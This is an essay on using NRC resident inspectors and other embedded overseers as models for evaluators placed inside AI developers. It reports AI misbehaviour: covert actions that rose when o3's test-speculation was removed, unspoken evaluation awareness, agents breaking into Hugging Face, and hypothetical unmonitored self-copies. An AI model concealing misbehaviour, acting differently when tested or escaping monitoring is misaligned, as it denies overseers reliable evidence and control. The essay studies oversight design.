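# Nuclear resident inspectors, aviation designees and bank examiners as models for embedded oversight of AI developers

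## What embedded oversight is and why it is proposed for AI developers

Embedded oversight means checking a company through people who work inside it continuously, with standing access to its staff, records or systems. Several American industries have relied on it for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, authorises engineers employed by manufacturers to make some certification decisions on its behalf. Bank regulators assign permanent teams to the largest banks. Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the reactors in US warships, posts representatives with the contractors that design and build them. In autumn 2026 frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began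 to admit outside assessors on broadly similar lines. These assessors are usually called embedded evaluators, and so far their access is by contract or voluntary agreement, not by law.

Embedded overseers spend more time inside a company than most other overseers do. A periodic inspector sees only what is there during the visit. In product approval, a regulator examines a specific product, such as a drug or an aircraft design, and decides whether to allow its sale. An outside audit is closer to embedding because auditors read internal records, but an auditor normally has a fixed scope and a past period to cover, and the job ends with an opinion. An embedded overseer can watch managers reach a decision, ask about it the next day, and learn what is normal at that company well enough to notice when it changes.

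These forms of oversight overlap in practice. FAA designees are embedded but also approve products, and bank teams conduct scheduled examinations that look a lot like audits. Embedded overseers also don't always need to work on site. A nuclear inspector has to be in the plant to see the pumps and valves, but much of what a bank examiner needs is in documents that can be read elsewhere.

### Four established designs

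A resident inspector is an NRC employee who works permanently at one nuclear plant. Each site has at least two, with an office on the premises, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector*. On a given day they may visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch a repair or a test of an important system, and ask plant employees whether anything worries them, according to a 2022 NRC description of the job. They also read the plant's corrective action documents, which are its own records of problems and fixes. An older NRC report to Congress describes an inspector who walks the site without an escort and retrieves documents without help. According to the same report, no single inspector knows every technical area, so the resident works as a generalist and specialists cover the rest. The results go into public quarterly reports, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

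A designee is a private person, often the manufacturer's own employee, whom the FAA authorises to determine whether part of an aircraft design, such as the wiring of a fuel pump, complies with a particular regulation. Larger manufacturers may hold an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA delegates this work to a unit inside the company rather than to named individuals. The FAA delegates because a new airliner raises far more compliance questions than its own engineers can answer, and many of the people best able to answer them work for the manufacturer. The FAA supervises the designees and decides how much to delegate.

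A bank examiner is a government supervisor who reviews a bank's condition and risk management. At the largest US banks, a standing team of examiners follows one institution from year to year. The Federal Reserve supplies the team for the holding company, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supplies one for the national bank inside it. Examiners regularly read internal reports, meet with the board and managers at all levels, and examine a few topics in depth each year. They focus more on whether the bank has a competent way of deciding which loans to make than on whether a given loan is sound. Their ratings are confidential, so the public sees much less of their work than of an NRC inspector's.

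Naval Reactors, a joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy, differs from the other examples because it is customer, technical authority and regulator at once. Its representatives work at the laboratories and shipyards that design, build and service naval reactors, and they report to the office's headquarters rather than to the contractor. They check compliance with requirements that Naval Reactors wrote or approved. The NRC leaves the running of a civilian plant to the licensee, the company that holds the operating licence, whereas Naval Reactors makes the important technical decisions itself and uses its people on site to see that contractors carry them out.

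### Five questions for comparing them

These arrangements are only loosely similar. They differ in who employs the overseer, who pays, what the overseer may see, what standard the overseer judges against, and what the overseer can do about a problem.

| | NRC resident inspectors | FAA designees | Bank examiners | Naval Reactors representatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who employs the overseer?** | The NRC | Often the manufacturer | The Federal Reserve, the OCC or another regulator | Naval Reactors |
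| **Who pays?** | Mostly the licensees, through fees to the NRC | Usually the manufacturer, directly | Mostly the banks, through assessments | Taxpayers, through the Navy and Energy Department budgets |
| **What may the overseer see?** | The plant, its records and its staff, without an escort | Design data and test results for the delegated work | Books, internal reports and staff at every level | The contractor's work on naval reactors |
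| **What is the standard?** | NRC regulations and the plant's licence | FAA airworthiness regulations | Banking law and a broad test of "safety and soundness" | Naval Reactors' own technical requirements |
| **What can the overseer do?** | Raise the problem with the plant and with the NRC, which can take enforcement action | Refuse to approve; the FAA can overrule or take back the work | Demand corrections; the regulator can lower ratings and issue orders | Report to headquarters, which can order changes or stop the work |

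Who employs an overseer and who funds the overseer's salary are separate questions. A resident inspector draws a federal salary, although the NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Those companies cannot negotiate the fee or choose another regulator. A designee is paid directly by the manufacturer, which also decides on promotions. A compulsory fee that passes through an agency affects an overseer's independence very differently from a contract the company may decline to renew.

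Both questions relate to regulatory capture, in which an overseer gradually comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of those it oversees. Capture can happen without bribery, through the hope of a later job at the company or through years of working alongside people the overseer has come to like and trust. Embedding raises the risk because the close contact that keeps overseers well informed also makes it harder for them to stay independent. According to the NRC, when Congress asked it to report on resident inspectors, one of the two concerns Congress stated was that inspectors might lose their objectivity through frequent contact with plant staff.

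Standards matter more for AI than the table suggests, because all four industries already have them. An NRC inspector can show that a plant departed from a specific regulation or licence condition. Bank examiners have looser standards, so they argue with banks about them. AI evaluators have very few standards to cite. Several told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that no standards govern how they work with the companies they evaluate or what their reports must include.

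On-site inspectors usually have less power than people imagine. A resident inspector who finds something serious tells the operators and management at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which then considers enforcement. Operators listen because the inspector is backed by the NRC, which notes that its authority to inspect comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. An embedded evaluator working under a contract has no such agency behind them.

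### Why testing a finished model is not enough

The case for placing outsiders inside AI developers starts with criticism of how external testing has worked. Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model only at its final checkpoint (the last copy saved during training), shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, gives three reasons why this is inadequate. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and, by its own account, had spent the preceding months taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the conclusion. Other researchers had given the same reasons before Apollo Research had that ambition.

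A simpler complaint is that the tests are rushed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model but got four, NPR reported. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. Rushed testing is a problem, but a developer could fix it simply by handing the model over sooner. Apollo Research's three reasons would still apply if the evaluators had a year.

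One of them concerns timing. Some of the most severe risks may arise during internal deployment, when a developer uses its own model inside the company, often before any public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, explains that the internal model may have different safeguards and permissions from the version customers eventually get, that staff have privileged access to it, and that the company applies it to its most valuable work, including automating AI research. According to the primer, such a model might be able to modify code and run commands on company infrastructure, and staff may discover what it can do through daily use rather than systematic tests. A model that worked against its developer in that setting could set up an unmonitored copy of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Even if the final checkpoint passed its tests, those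 tests would come after this risky period.

Earlier and more frequent testing would address part of this problem without placing overseers inside the developer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has suggested testing at intervals across a model's life cycle, for instance whenever a model in training overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks or when a developer connects it to new tools. Such a schedule would help a lot to track what models can do, but it would reveal less about what a model did with its permissions between tests or how the engineers reacted when they found out.

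Apollo Research also argues that the danger a model poses can depend as much on the company's habits and safeguards as on the model itself. For example, it matters whether monitoring covers every place the model is running and how staff respond to an alarming log entry. Asking the model more test questions will not settle either matter. The closest nuclear equivalent is the resident inspector reading corrective action documents to see how the plant usually deals with faults, rather than to examine any one fault. An outside auditor could learn some of this by reading the monitoring policy and sampling the records, but it is much easier to learn from inside whether people still follow the policy in the last week before a launch.

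The remaining reason is specific to AI. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and to behave differently as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports a direct measurement of the effect, from a joint project with OpenAI on o3, a model that writes out a chain of thought before it acts. When researchers removed the passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions (roughly, misbehaviour that the model conceals) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluation awareness therefore made o3 look safer than it was, although the tests still detected covert actions.

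Awareness that a model never puts into words is a harder problem. Anthropic looked for it in its Mythos Preview model with probes, tools that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Apollo Research reports that the probes showed signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned its awareness in 0.8%. An outsider who saw only questions and answers could not have found either number, and one who also saw the chain of thought would have found only the smaller one.

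This last argument supports embedding less directly than the other two. It shows that evaluators need deeper access to reasoning text, activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards, but Apollo Research suggests that such work could take place in protected, isolated environments. That requires a secure facility more than a permanent on-site evaluator. Embedding does help by giving evaluators records of the model doing real work, which the model has less reason to mistake for a test.

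Tests on finished models still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that evaluations have produced fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. But such evidence gets weaker as models get better at recognising tests.

Apollo Research gives two reasons for using outside evaluators, even though a developer's own safety staff already have all the access an embedded evaluator could want. It grants that developers know their own training runs better than any third party could. The first reason is credibility, because a developer cannot prove a claim about its training without exposing trade secrets, whereas a third party can examine the secrets and publish only the conclusion. The second is that detecting a scheming model takes different skills from building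 a good one, and an outside group can practise those skills at several companies.

Until 2026, embedded oversight of AI developers was discussed mostly in policy papers. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI and other developers disclosed further incidents. Apollo Research argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. In September, leading developers promised outsiders employee-like access, and in November Apollo Research announced *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), under which six of its people will spend four months working within OpenAI. Promises of access leave most of the five questions open. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promises but warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little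 if evaluators have too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on what a company trains next.

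## The view that government inspectors should be stationed on site, as at nuclear plants

Bennett writes in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* that people who imagine strict regulation of AI developers often picture the NRC's resident inspectors. They do so understandably, since a resident has far more standing at a plant than any embedded evaluator has at an AI developer today. But the NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, sent inspectors on visits for nearly two decades before stationing any at plants. They changed course because of complaints that visiting inspectors saw too little, much like the complaint about testing finished AI models.

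### How the NRC came to post inspectors at plants

*NRC Inspection Alternatives* (Volgenau, 1977), written for the agency's Commissioners by the director of its inspection office, described how little inspectors saw at first hand. They worked from five regional offices and visited each operating reactor about twice a month, for two or three days at a time. They spent about 25% of their time on site, and only 20% to 30% of that time watching work or taking their own measurements. They spent much of the rest of their time on site reading procedures and records. An inspector therefore spent about 5% to 8% of the working year observing plants directly, and for most of the rest the NRC had to trust the licensee's own account.

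In June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission began a trial in which two inspectors moved close to four reactor sites, covering two each. The trial ran until October 1976, according to Lochbaum's *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (2014). Volgenau's office concluded that the two inspectors used their time better and had easier access to plant records, and that plant staff took the rules more seriously the more they dealt with an inspector. The evidence was thin, because the trial had only two inspectors and the office that ran it also evaluated it.

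Volgenau then compared five ways of organising inspection, with staff and costs projected for 1981.

| Option | Inspection office staff | Cost per year | Hours on site per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional inspectors only, as before | 925 | $43.1 million | 175,000 |
| Inspectors living near clusters of plants | 1,098 | $51.3 million | 220,000 |
| Full-time inspectors at every site | 1,147 | $55.4 million | 375,000 |
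| Inspectors at operating plants day and night | 1,410 | $66.9 million | 825,000 |
| Full-time inspectors at every site, plus one in each control room day and night | 1,784 | $80.5 million | 1,320,000 |

Volgenau recommended full-time inspectors at every site. This would cost about 30% more than the existing programme and give the NRC more than twice the hours on site, and his office expected an eightfold increase in direct observation and measurement. Day-and-night presence would have doubled the hours again but added only modestly to direct observation, because little of importance happened on the quiet shifts. Volgenau also thought it would be hard to give a highly qualified inspector enough to do at night. This case against night shifts may not apply to an AI developer, whose agents can keep working after the staff go home.

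The licensee remained responsible for safety under every option. In Volgenau's words, the programme reflected the belief that "safety cannot be inspected into a plant". Safety comes from careful design, good people and competent management, and the inspector checks that the licensee provides them.

The Commissioners approved the plan in 1977, and the first postings, to 20 sites, followed in 1978. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the NRC came under heavy pressure to move faster. A year later it had residents at 53 sites, 13 of them still under construction, according to its chairman's letter to a Senate subcommittee, NRC (1980). By 1981 every operating plant had at least one. The chairman admitted that, because of the rush, the regional offices had lost many of their experienced inspectors to the plants, and some inspectors had got into serious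 financial difficulty selling one house and buying another.

### What congressional auditors found in 1979

While this expansion was under way, a Senate committee asked Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), to review the NRC's inspections. GAO concluded in *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) that residents should help improve safety, though they would not necessarily prevent another Three Mile Island. It also found that nobody could show whether residents had improved safety so far, because the NRC had never set goals for its inspections or found a way to measure them.

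Several officials told GAO that resident inspectors had cited plants for fewer violations than expected. One resident had reported 14 violations in a year, and another only two. One official guessed that residents were losing their objectivity, while a colleague suggested that they were passing the violations they found to regional inspectors. The new director of the inspection office wasn't sure the numbers were low and didn't know what it would mean if they were, and GAO agreed. Counts of the problems that embedded evaluators report at an AI developer will also be hard to interpret, since a short list could come from a careful company or from an evaluator who has stopped looking hard.

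GAO's other criticisms were mostly about organisation. Residents said they spent 20% to 25% of their time on clerical work, and a few said as much as 60%. The NRC feared that plants might tamper with inspectors' mail, so residents had to collect it from a post office box that could be 25 to 30 miles away, which took some of them six to eight hours a week. Inspections tended to focus on checklists and records, although the NRC had created the job to move away from records. One resident worried about missing a serious problem because there was too little time to look around.

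Residents' training was also limited. A resident got seven days on a control-room simulator, while someone seeking an operator's licence got two or three months. Inspectors assigned to one broad type of reactor all trained on a Westinghouse simulator, even if another company had designed their plant. GAO wanted the NRC to post residents first at the plants with the worst records, but the regions had quotas to fill, so some residents had gone wherever people would volunteer to live.

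GAO also found no agreement on what resident inspectors should do in an emergency if, for example, they saw from the control room that a safety valve was open when it should be closed. Some NRC officials said inspectors should only observe, while others wanted them to do more. The question was reasonable in 1979, because a relief valve had stuck open at Three Mile Island and the operators hadn't realised.

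### What a resident does now

The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors, including a few at fuel factories and construction sites, according to a description it published in 2022. Its *Inspection Manual Chapter 2515 Appendix D, Plant Status* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out their routine.

Much of the job is knowing what state the plant is in. In the control room, the resident looks for equipment in an unexpected position, drifting readings and alarms that have stayed lit, and checks whether the operators have noticed them too. The resident asks what major work is planned for the day and whether the plant's risk calculations account for equipment that is out of service. Several times a week, the resident reads the logs, including the standing orders and night orders that managers leave for the operators. The resident also attends meetings, such as the plan-of-the-day meeting and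 the shift handover, to help decide where to spend the rest of the day.

On plant tours, the resident concentrates on the equipment that matters most for safety and on places that inspectors haven't been recently. The resident looks for corrosion, loose anchor bolts, standing water or charred cable, and for signs that someone has modified or tampered with equipment. The resident also looks for tired workers and is supposed to tell management about them immediately. Sometimes the resident follows an operator on a round to learn about unwritten workarounds. If the resident finds a defect, the plant should enter it in its corrective action records, and the resident checks that it has.

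The NRC counts all this as keeping up with the plant, not as inspection. Once the resident starts to evaluate a possible problem, or has spent more than about half an hour gathering information on it, the NRC wants the resident to switch to a formal inspection procedure. The routine work before that point doesn't have to appear in an inspection report, so the public reports leave out much of what a resident knows about a plant, and that may be the most useful part.

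Because residents are always on site, plant staff can't prepare for their arrival, and GAO thought this had made surprise visits from the regions less important. Workers can bring residents allegations about safety, and residents do some of their inspections at night and on weekends. When something goes wrong, they usually make the NRC's first assessment of it. The NRC has favored restraint on the question that divided officials in 1979. Its guidance for inspectors in the control room during an event aims to keep them from intruding on the operators' response. Residents can tell the agency what is happening while the operators run the plant.

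Residents can pass radiation concerns to specialists in the regional office. When they doubt that a worn component will still work, they consult regional and headquarters engineers, sending photographs if they can. This support is sometimes poor. In a 2014 survey by the NRC's inspector general, which Lochbaum reported, 52% of residents said they got timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions, and 20% said they couldn't easily find the right person at headquarters. Lochbaum, who taught briefly at the NRC's training centre, also saw some odd postings. After one new recruit did very well in the course on boiling water reactors, the NRC promptly sent them to a plant with a pressurised water reactor, the other main type.

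### Three problems that residents caught

The best-documented successes of resident inspectors appear in *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2010* (Lochbaum, 2011), which identifies three cases in which they did their job especially well. David Lochbaum directed the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has often accused the NRC of lax enforcement.

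At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, workers tested a pipe on Unit 1 that stops part of the cooling system from overfilling in an accident. No water came through because a valve gasket had broken up and clogged a filter. Units 2 and 3 had the same type of valve, but the owner declined to test them, arguing that the failure was isolated and that operators could route water around a blocked filter. The resident inspectors found that the manufacturer had already warned the owner that the other units' valves were just as vulnerable. They also found that routing water around the filter meant opening valves by hand inside the containment building, where nobody could safely go during an accident. When the owner tested the two units in February 2010, it found both filters clogged. The NRC issued a Yellow finding, the second most serious grade, because the owner had left two reactors impaired for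 nearly three months after the first failure.

In 2009, an emergency cooling pump system at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama leaked oil during a routine test. The owner reported the leak, then withdrew the report after deciding that the leak was too small to matter. The resident inspectors pointed out that the system runs for minutes in a test but might have to run for hours in an accident, and asked whether the oil would last that long. The owner looked again and concluded that it would not. Other American reactors used the same part, and the vendor recalled it.

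At Kewaunee in Wisconsin, the resident inspectors noticed that workers testing the emergency cooling system closed valves on a small pipe while the reactor was running. Two emergency pumps shared that pipe, and in some accidents both would have overheated without it. The company changed its procedure. Workers had tested the system this way since the plant opened in 1973, so the residents deserve credit for noticing what many others had missed. But those others included NRC inspectors, and the plant would have had a resident for almost thirty of those years.

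In two of these cases the problem was already visible, and the owner had an explanation for why it didn't matter. The residents had the time and the knowledge of the plant to find out whether the explanation was true. This is the strongest evidence for stationing inspectors on site, because an inspector visiting for three days with a checklist would probably have accepted the explanation. An embedded evaluator would need to do the same kind of checking at an AI developer, where an engineer might well describe an alarming log entry as a one-off.

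But three cases don't show how often residents succeed, and Lochbaum chose these because they were good. He estimated that NRC inspectors of all kinds, residents included, spent about 6,300 hours a year on each plant but audited only about 5% of its activities. The NRC also reported on 14 events in 2010 serious enough for it to send a special team, and nearly all grew out of known problems that the owner had left uncorrected. Lochbaum asked why an "inspection army" of this size hadn't caught at least one of them. He also accused the NRC of knowing about slow control rods at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and doing nothing except watch. Residents have missed much worse problems, most famously the corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio.

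### Filling the posts

It's hard to persuade trained engineers to live near a remote power station for a few years. The NRC offers residents a special pay scale and relocation and retention incentives, but it still has gaps. Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, according to Aird's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026), although this was better than in previous years. Government inspectors also depend on Congress passing a budget, and the federal shutdown late that year did more damage than the staffing gaps. Aird partly blames the shutdown for the NRC's failing grade on completing its minimum inspections, a problem the agency expects to disappear in 2026.

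New residents also take one to two years to get to know a plant fully, according to GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983). A nuclear plant changes slowly, so the knowledge stays useful for the rest of the posting. At an AI developer, much of what an evaluator learned in the first year might be out of date by the second.

The NRC has continued to support resident inspectors while cutting other inspection. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026) proposed changes that would bring the total cut in inspection hours to 38%, but assumed that every operating reactor would keep at least two residents. King's reasons were that residents observe plants daily, respond quickly to events and detect problems early. Under the plan, residents would take over a little of the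 regional teams' work. The agency is also creating an Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector, according to Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization update* (2026).

King limited the assumption to today's large reactors, however. The NRC is still working out how to oversee advanced reactors, the newer designs that companies now want to build, and has not decided whether they need residents. So the agency, which has run the programme for nearly fifty years, treats the need for residents as dependent on the type of plant.

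### The case for copying it at AI developers

Bennett argues for what he calls dedicated continuous supervision, in which regulators follow each company all the time and can demand almost any information. He argues that companies learn to game predictable reports and inspections, but find it much harder to game a regulator who may ask for anything. Complex organisations also develop their own habits, which outsiders understand only if they stay with one company. In an industry that moves quickly, regulators who work to a schedule may miss "fast-moving disasters that fall between scheduled examinations". Bennett applies this argument especially to internal deployment.

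Supervision like this is expensive, so Bennett thinks it makes sense only where accidents would be very damaging and there are few companies. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, while Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI. The NRC's minimum of two residents per site would mean at most 12 inspectors, although a company with several offices and thousands of employees would surely need more than two.

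Bennett doesn't think inspectors need to be stationed on site, and warns against "fetishising" physical presence. Bennett argues that AI supervisors, like bank examiners, could do most of their work remotely, except perhaps when security requires them to examine a model's internals at the company. This is persuasive for reviewing records. But resident inspectors at Oconee and Browns Ferry were useful partly because they kept arguing with people who wanted to move on, which is probably easier face to face.

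Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes a more urgent case in an essay written after the Hugging Face attack. Leicht wants a few outsiders inside each lab at all times, who would "hang out in the OpenAI Slack, sit in the cafeteria, sniff around logs" and ask to talk to executives. Like Apollo Research, Leicht thinks that tests on a finished product can come too late, because many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up training. Leicht compares this to fireworks, where past a certain point it's better to check whether the person lighting the rocket is drunk than to keep examining the rocket. Leicht also wants the same people to investigate incidents, and complains that evaluators whom developers invite in after an accident get six days and then have to explain what they weren't allowed to do.

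Leicht's proposal resembles resident inspection, except that the people on site would come from independent evaluation organisations, with the government's backing. Leicht gives several reasons for not using civil servants. Evaluators have expertise that the government lacks. Several departments are competing to control AI policy, so a team that one of them built might lose its role if another won, whereas outside evaluators could work for whichever department won. Evaluators also get on with the labs' safety teams, and Leicht predicts that a Slack channel would go quiet if government staff joined it. Leicht also considers it too intrusive for officials to sit inside private companies, and cites the Chinese Communist Party as the example to avoid.

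The last of these arguments is the weakest, at least on American evidence. The NRC has had officials inside private power companies since the 1970s, and the usual complaint is that they might become too friendly. The argument about expertise is stronger. The NRC had five regional offices of inspectors to draw on when it began its programme, and it still ran short. Leicht describes CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, as talented but caught up in the politics of the Commerce Department. Private evaluators are short of people too. Leicht regards METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, as the closest thing to a complete embedded evaluator, with Apollo Research getting there, and admits that the rest are far from able to do the whole job.

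Leicht's evaluators would have little power of their own. They would report what they saw to the government, which would decide whether to act. Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time, and so suggests starting with what amounts to a phone call from the White House asking the labs to let evaluators in. Leicht thinks the labs would agree, because companies preparing to sell shares don't want a fight with the administration. That might well get evaluators into the labs, but their access would depend on the goodwill of whoever made the call, while a resident inspector has the backing of a statute and a licence.

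Leicht accepts that evaluators who know the labs well may go easy on them, but thinks the problem is worse now because developers can choose whether to be evaluated, and that evaluators could be tougher if the government required it. This is plausible, but requiring evaluation doesn't remove the problem. Nuclear plants have never been able to refuse a resident inspector, and GAO still thought that inspectors would find it hard to stay objective, particularly when posted alone. Leicht suggests rotating the evaluators and having more organisations do the work, and concedes that the government would need some staff of its own to oversee them.

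Those staff could outnumber the inspectors on site. The NRC planned to have 174 residents by the end of 1981, and Volgenau had projected that the inspection office would then need 1,147 people. That total covered inspection of every kind of licensee, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the NRC expected to need several more people elsewhere for each inspector at a plant.

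## How the NRC turns an inspector's finding into a graded response

When a resident inspector reports a broken pump, the NRC decides how to respond mostly by rules it has published in advance. These rules form the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), which the NRC has used since April 2000 to inspect reactors, rate what inspectors find and choose a response. Proposals for overseeing AI developers, including Leicht's, usually say much less about how to respond to an inspector's findings.

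### Why the NRC gave up its earlier ratings

Before 2000, NRC managers periodically graded each plant in broad areas such as operations and maintenance. According to King, people considered these grades inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency. A company with a poor grade could find it hard to tell which problems had caused it, or what the NRC would do if the grade fell again. The ROP ties the NRC's response to how much risk each problem adds, so a company can work out the consequences from the rules.

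The NRC started by dividing safety into seven "cornerstones". Four concern the reactor: preventing events that disrupt it, maintaining the systems that respond to such events, preserving the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and preparing for emergencies. Two concern radiation exposure, one for workers and one for the public, and the seventh is security.

Every operating reactor receives a minimum programme of inspections, called the baseline, whatever its record. The NRC divides each cornerstone into inspection areas, such as fire protection or the position of valves in safety systems. A written procedure for each area sets how many samples inspectors should check and roughly how long this should take. Residents and regional specialists split the work.

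Every quarter, companies also send the NRC performance indicators, which are counts of events that are hard to dispute, such as scrams (sudden reactor shutdowns). If a count passes a set threshold, the indicator changes colour and counts against the plant much as an inspector's finding would. A company can't avoid further action by waiting for the number to recover. According to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual chapter containing the current rules, the agency then opens a substitute finding and keeps it open until inspectors are satisfied that the company has dealt with the cause.

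The companies compile these numbers themselves. Inspectors used to verify them under a separate procedure, but the NRC abolished it in 2026 because it had rarely turned up errors that mattered. Inspectors now check the numbers during other work.

### From a problem to a colour

An inspector's finding starts as a "performance deficiency", meaning the plant failed to meet a requirement and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. Random equipment failures don't count. The inspector writes down the requirement, the facts and the link between the lapse and the damage, then chooses the cornerstone that the deficiency affects. Inspectors should leave out "any hypothetical situations, failures, or occurrences", according to the NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026).

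The inspector then decides whether the problem is more than minor. The plant has to correct a minor problem, but the NRC doesn't normally write it up. If the problem is more than minor, it becomes a finding and gets a colour.

For faults in the equipment that protects the reactor, the colour usually depends on how much the fault raised core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that the reactor's fuel is seriously damaged. Analysts calculate the increase with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that adds up the likelihoods of the different ways an accident could unfold. They run the model with and without the fault, then adjust the difference for how long the fault lasted. Each boundary between colours is ten times the one below it.

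| Colour | Added core damage frequency, per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Low |
| Yellow | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

Suppose a maintenance error leaves an emergency cooling pump unable to start. The analysts estimate that a plant running in this state all year would have an extra 2 in 100,000 chance of core damage. The pump was broken for three months, so the added risk is a quarter of that, or 5 in a million. This falls between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, so the finding is White.

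The rating depends as much on how long the fault lasted as on the fault itself. The same broken pump would be Green if someone had fixed it within about 18 days, and Yellow if it had stayed broken for more than six months. A company that wants a lower rating therefore has good reason to dispute when the pump broke, which may be hard to establish if nobody had tried to start it for weeks.

The calculation is also less exact than it looks, because the model depends on estimates of how often pumps fail and operators make mistakes. But it gives the NRC and the company something specific to disagree about, whereas under the old grades they could only argue about whether the managers' overall impression was fair.

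The NRC rates lapses in security, emergency planning and radiation protection against written descriptions of what went wrong, rather than by core damage frequency, because these lapses rarely change the chance of damaging the fuel. It can change these descriptions. In August 2026, it stopped treating a "substantial potential for overexposure" of a worker as grounds for a rating above Green, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026). Such a case is now only a sign that the problem is more than minor.

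An AI developer would have to start with descriptions like these. An embedded evaluator could not rate findings the way the NRC rates a broken pump, because nobody can calculate how much an unmonitored agent adds to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. But the evaluator and the developer could agree beforehand that some events are always serious, such as an agent reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated test.

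### The Action Matrix

The NRC collects the findings and indicators for each plant and looks up its response in a table called the Action Matrix, whose columns run from normal performance to a shutdown. The NRC revised the rules for entering each column in May 2026.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the company identified itself | Baseline inspection only |
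| 2 | One or more other White results | A supplemental inspection of the company's analysis of causes |
| 3 | One Yellow result | A broader supplemental inspection, with the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | The broadest supplemental inspection, including safety culture; written commitments from the company; possibly an order |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will protect the public | An order to shut down |

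Suppose a resident inspector discovered the broken pump in the example. The White finding puts the plant in Column 2. The company has to enter the fault in its corrective action records and work out why it happened. NRC inspectors then carry out a supplemental inspection under procedure 95001 to review the company's explanation and its plan to prevent a repeat. An NRC branch chief or division director also discusses these with the company. If the inspectors are satisfied, the NRC closes the finding and the plant returns to Column 1. Otherwise the finding stays open, even if the pump has been repaired, and the inspectors come back.

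The outcome would be different if the company's own staff had found the fault. Since the revision, a White finding that a company identifies itself no longer moves the plant out of Column 1, and inspectors review the company's analysis as part of their routine work. The change is meant to encourage companies to look for their own problems, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's analysis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. The idea makes sense, and AI developers would probably welcome a similar rule, but it gives companies a new reason to argue about who found a problem first.

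The other change, which is more lenient, is that several White findings can no longer add up to put a plant in Column 3. A plant with four White findings therefore sits in the same column as a plant with one. If the findings fall under the same cornerstone, the company is still supposed to look for a common cause, but it no longer faces the broader inspection.

From Column 3 upwards, more senior people get involved. The NRC's regional administrator, or a deputy, meets the company's senior managers about a Yellow finding, and inspectors look for weaknesses in safety culture, the attitudes and habits that determine whether staff put safety first. In Column 4, the company must have outsiders assess its safety culture, and its managers are expected to meet the NRC's commissioners within about six months. The plant can't leave Column 4 until it has met its written commitments, even if the NRC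 has closed the original findings. The NRC may then continue some of the extra scrutiny for another two years.

A finding counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors told the company about it. A plant can therefore enter Column 4 for two Yellow findings even if the NRC closed one a few weeks before inspectors found the other.

The ROP made smaller decisions more mechanical, but the one with the greatest consequences, placing a plant in Column 5, still depends on judgement. Column 5 has no numerical threshold. The NRC gives examples, such as repeated serious violations or a pattern of failing to fix problems it has already raised, but it has to judge whether it still trusts the company to run the plant. It generally expects a plant to pass through Column 4 first, but it doesn't have to wait, because the ROP does not limit its legal power to act. Its managers can also depart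 from the prescribed response in other columns with approval from the agency's top staff official, who must inform the commissioners.

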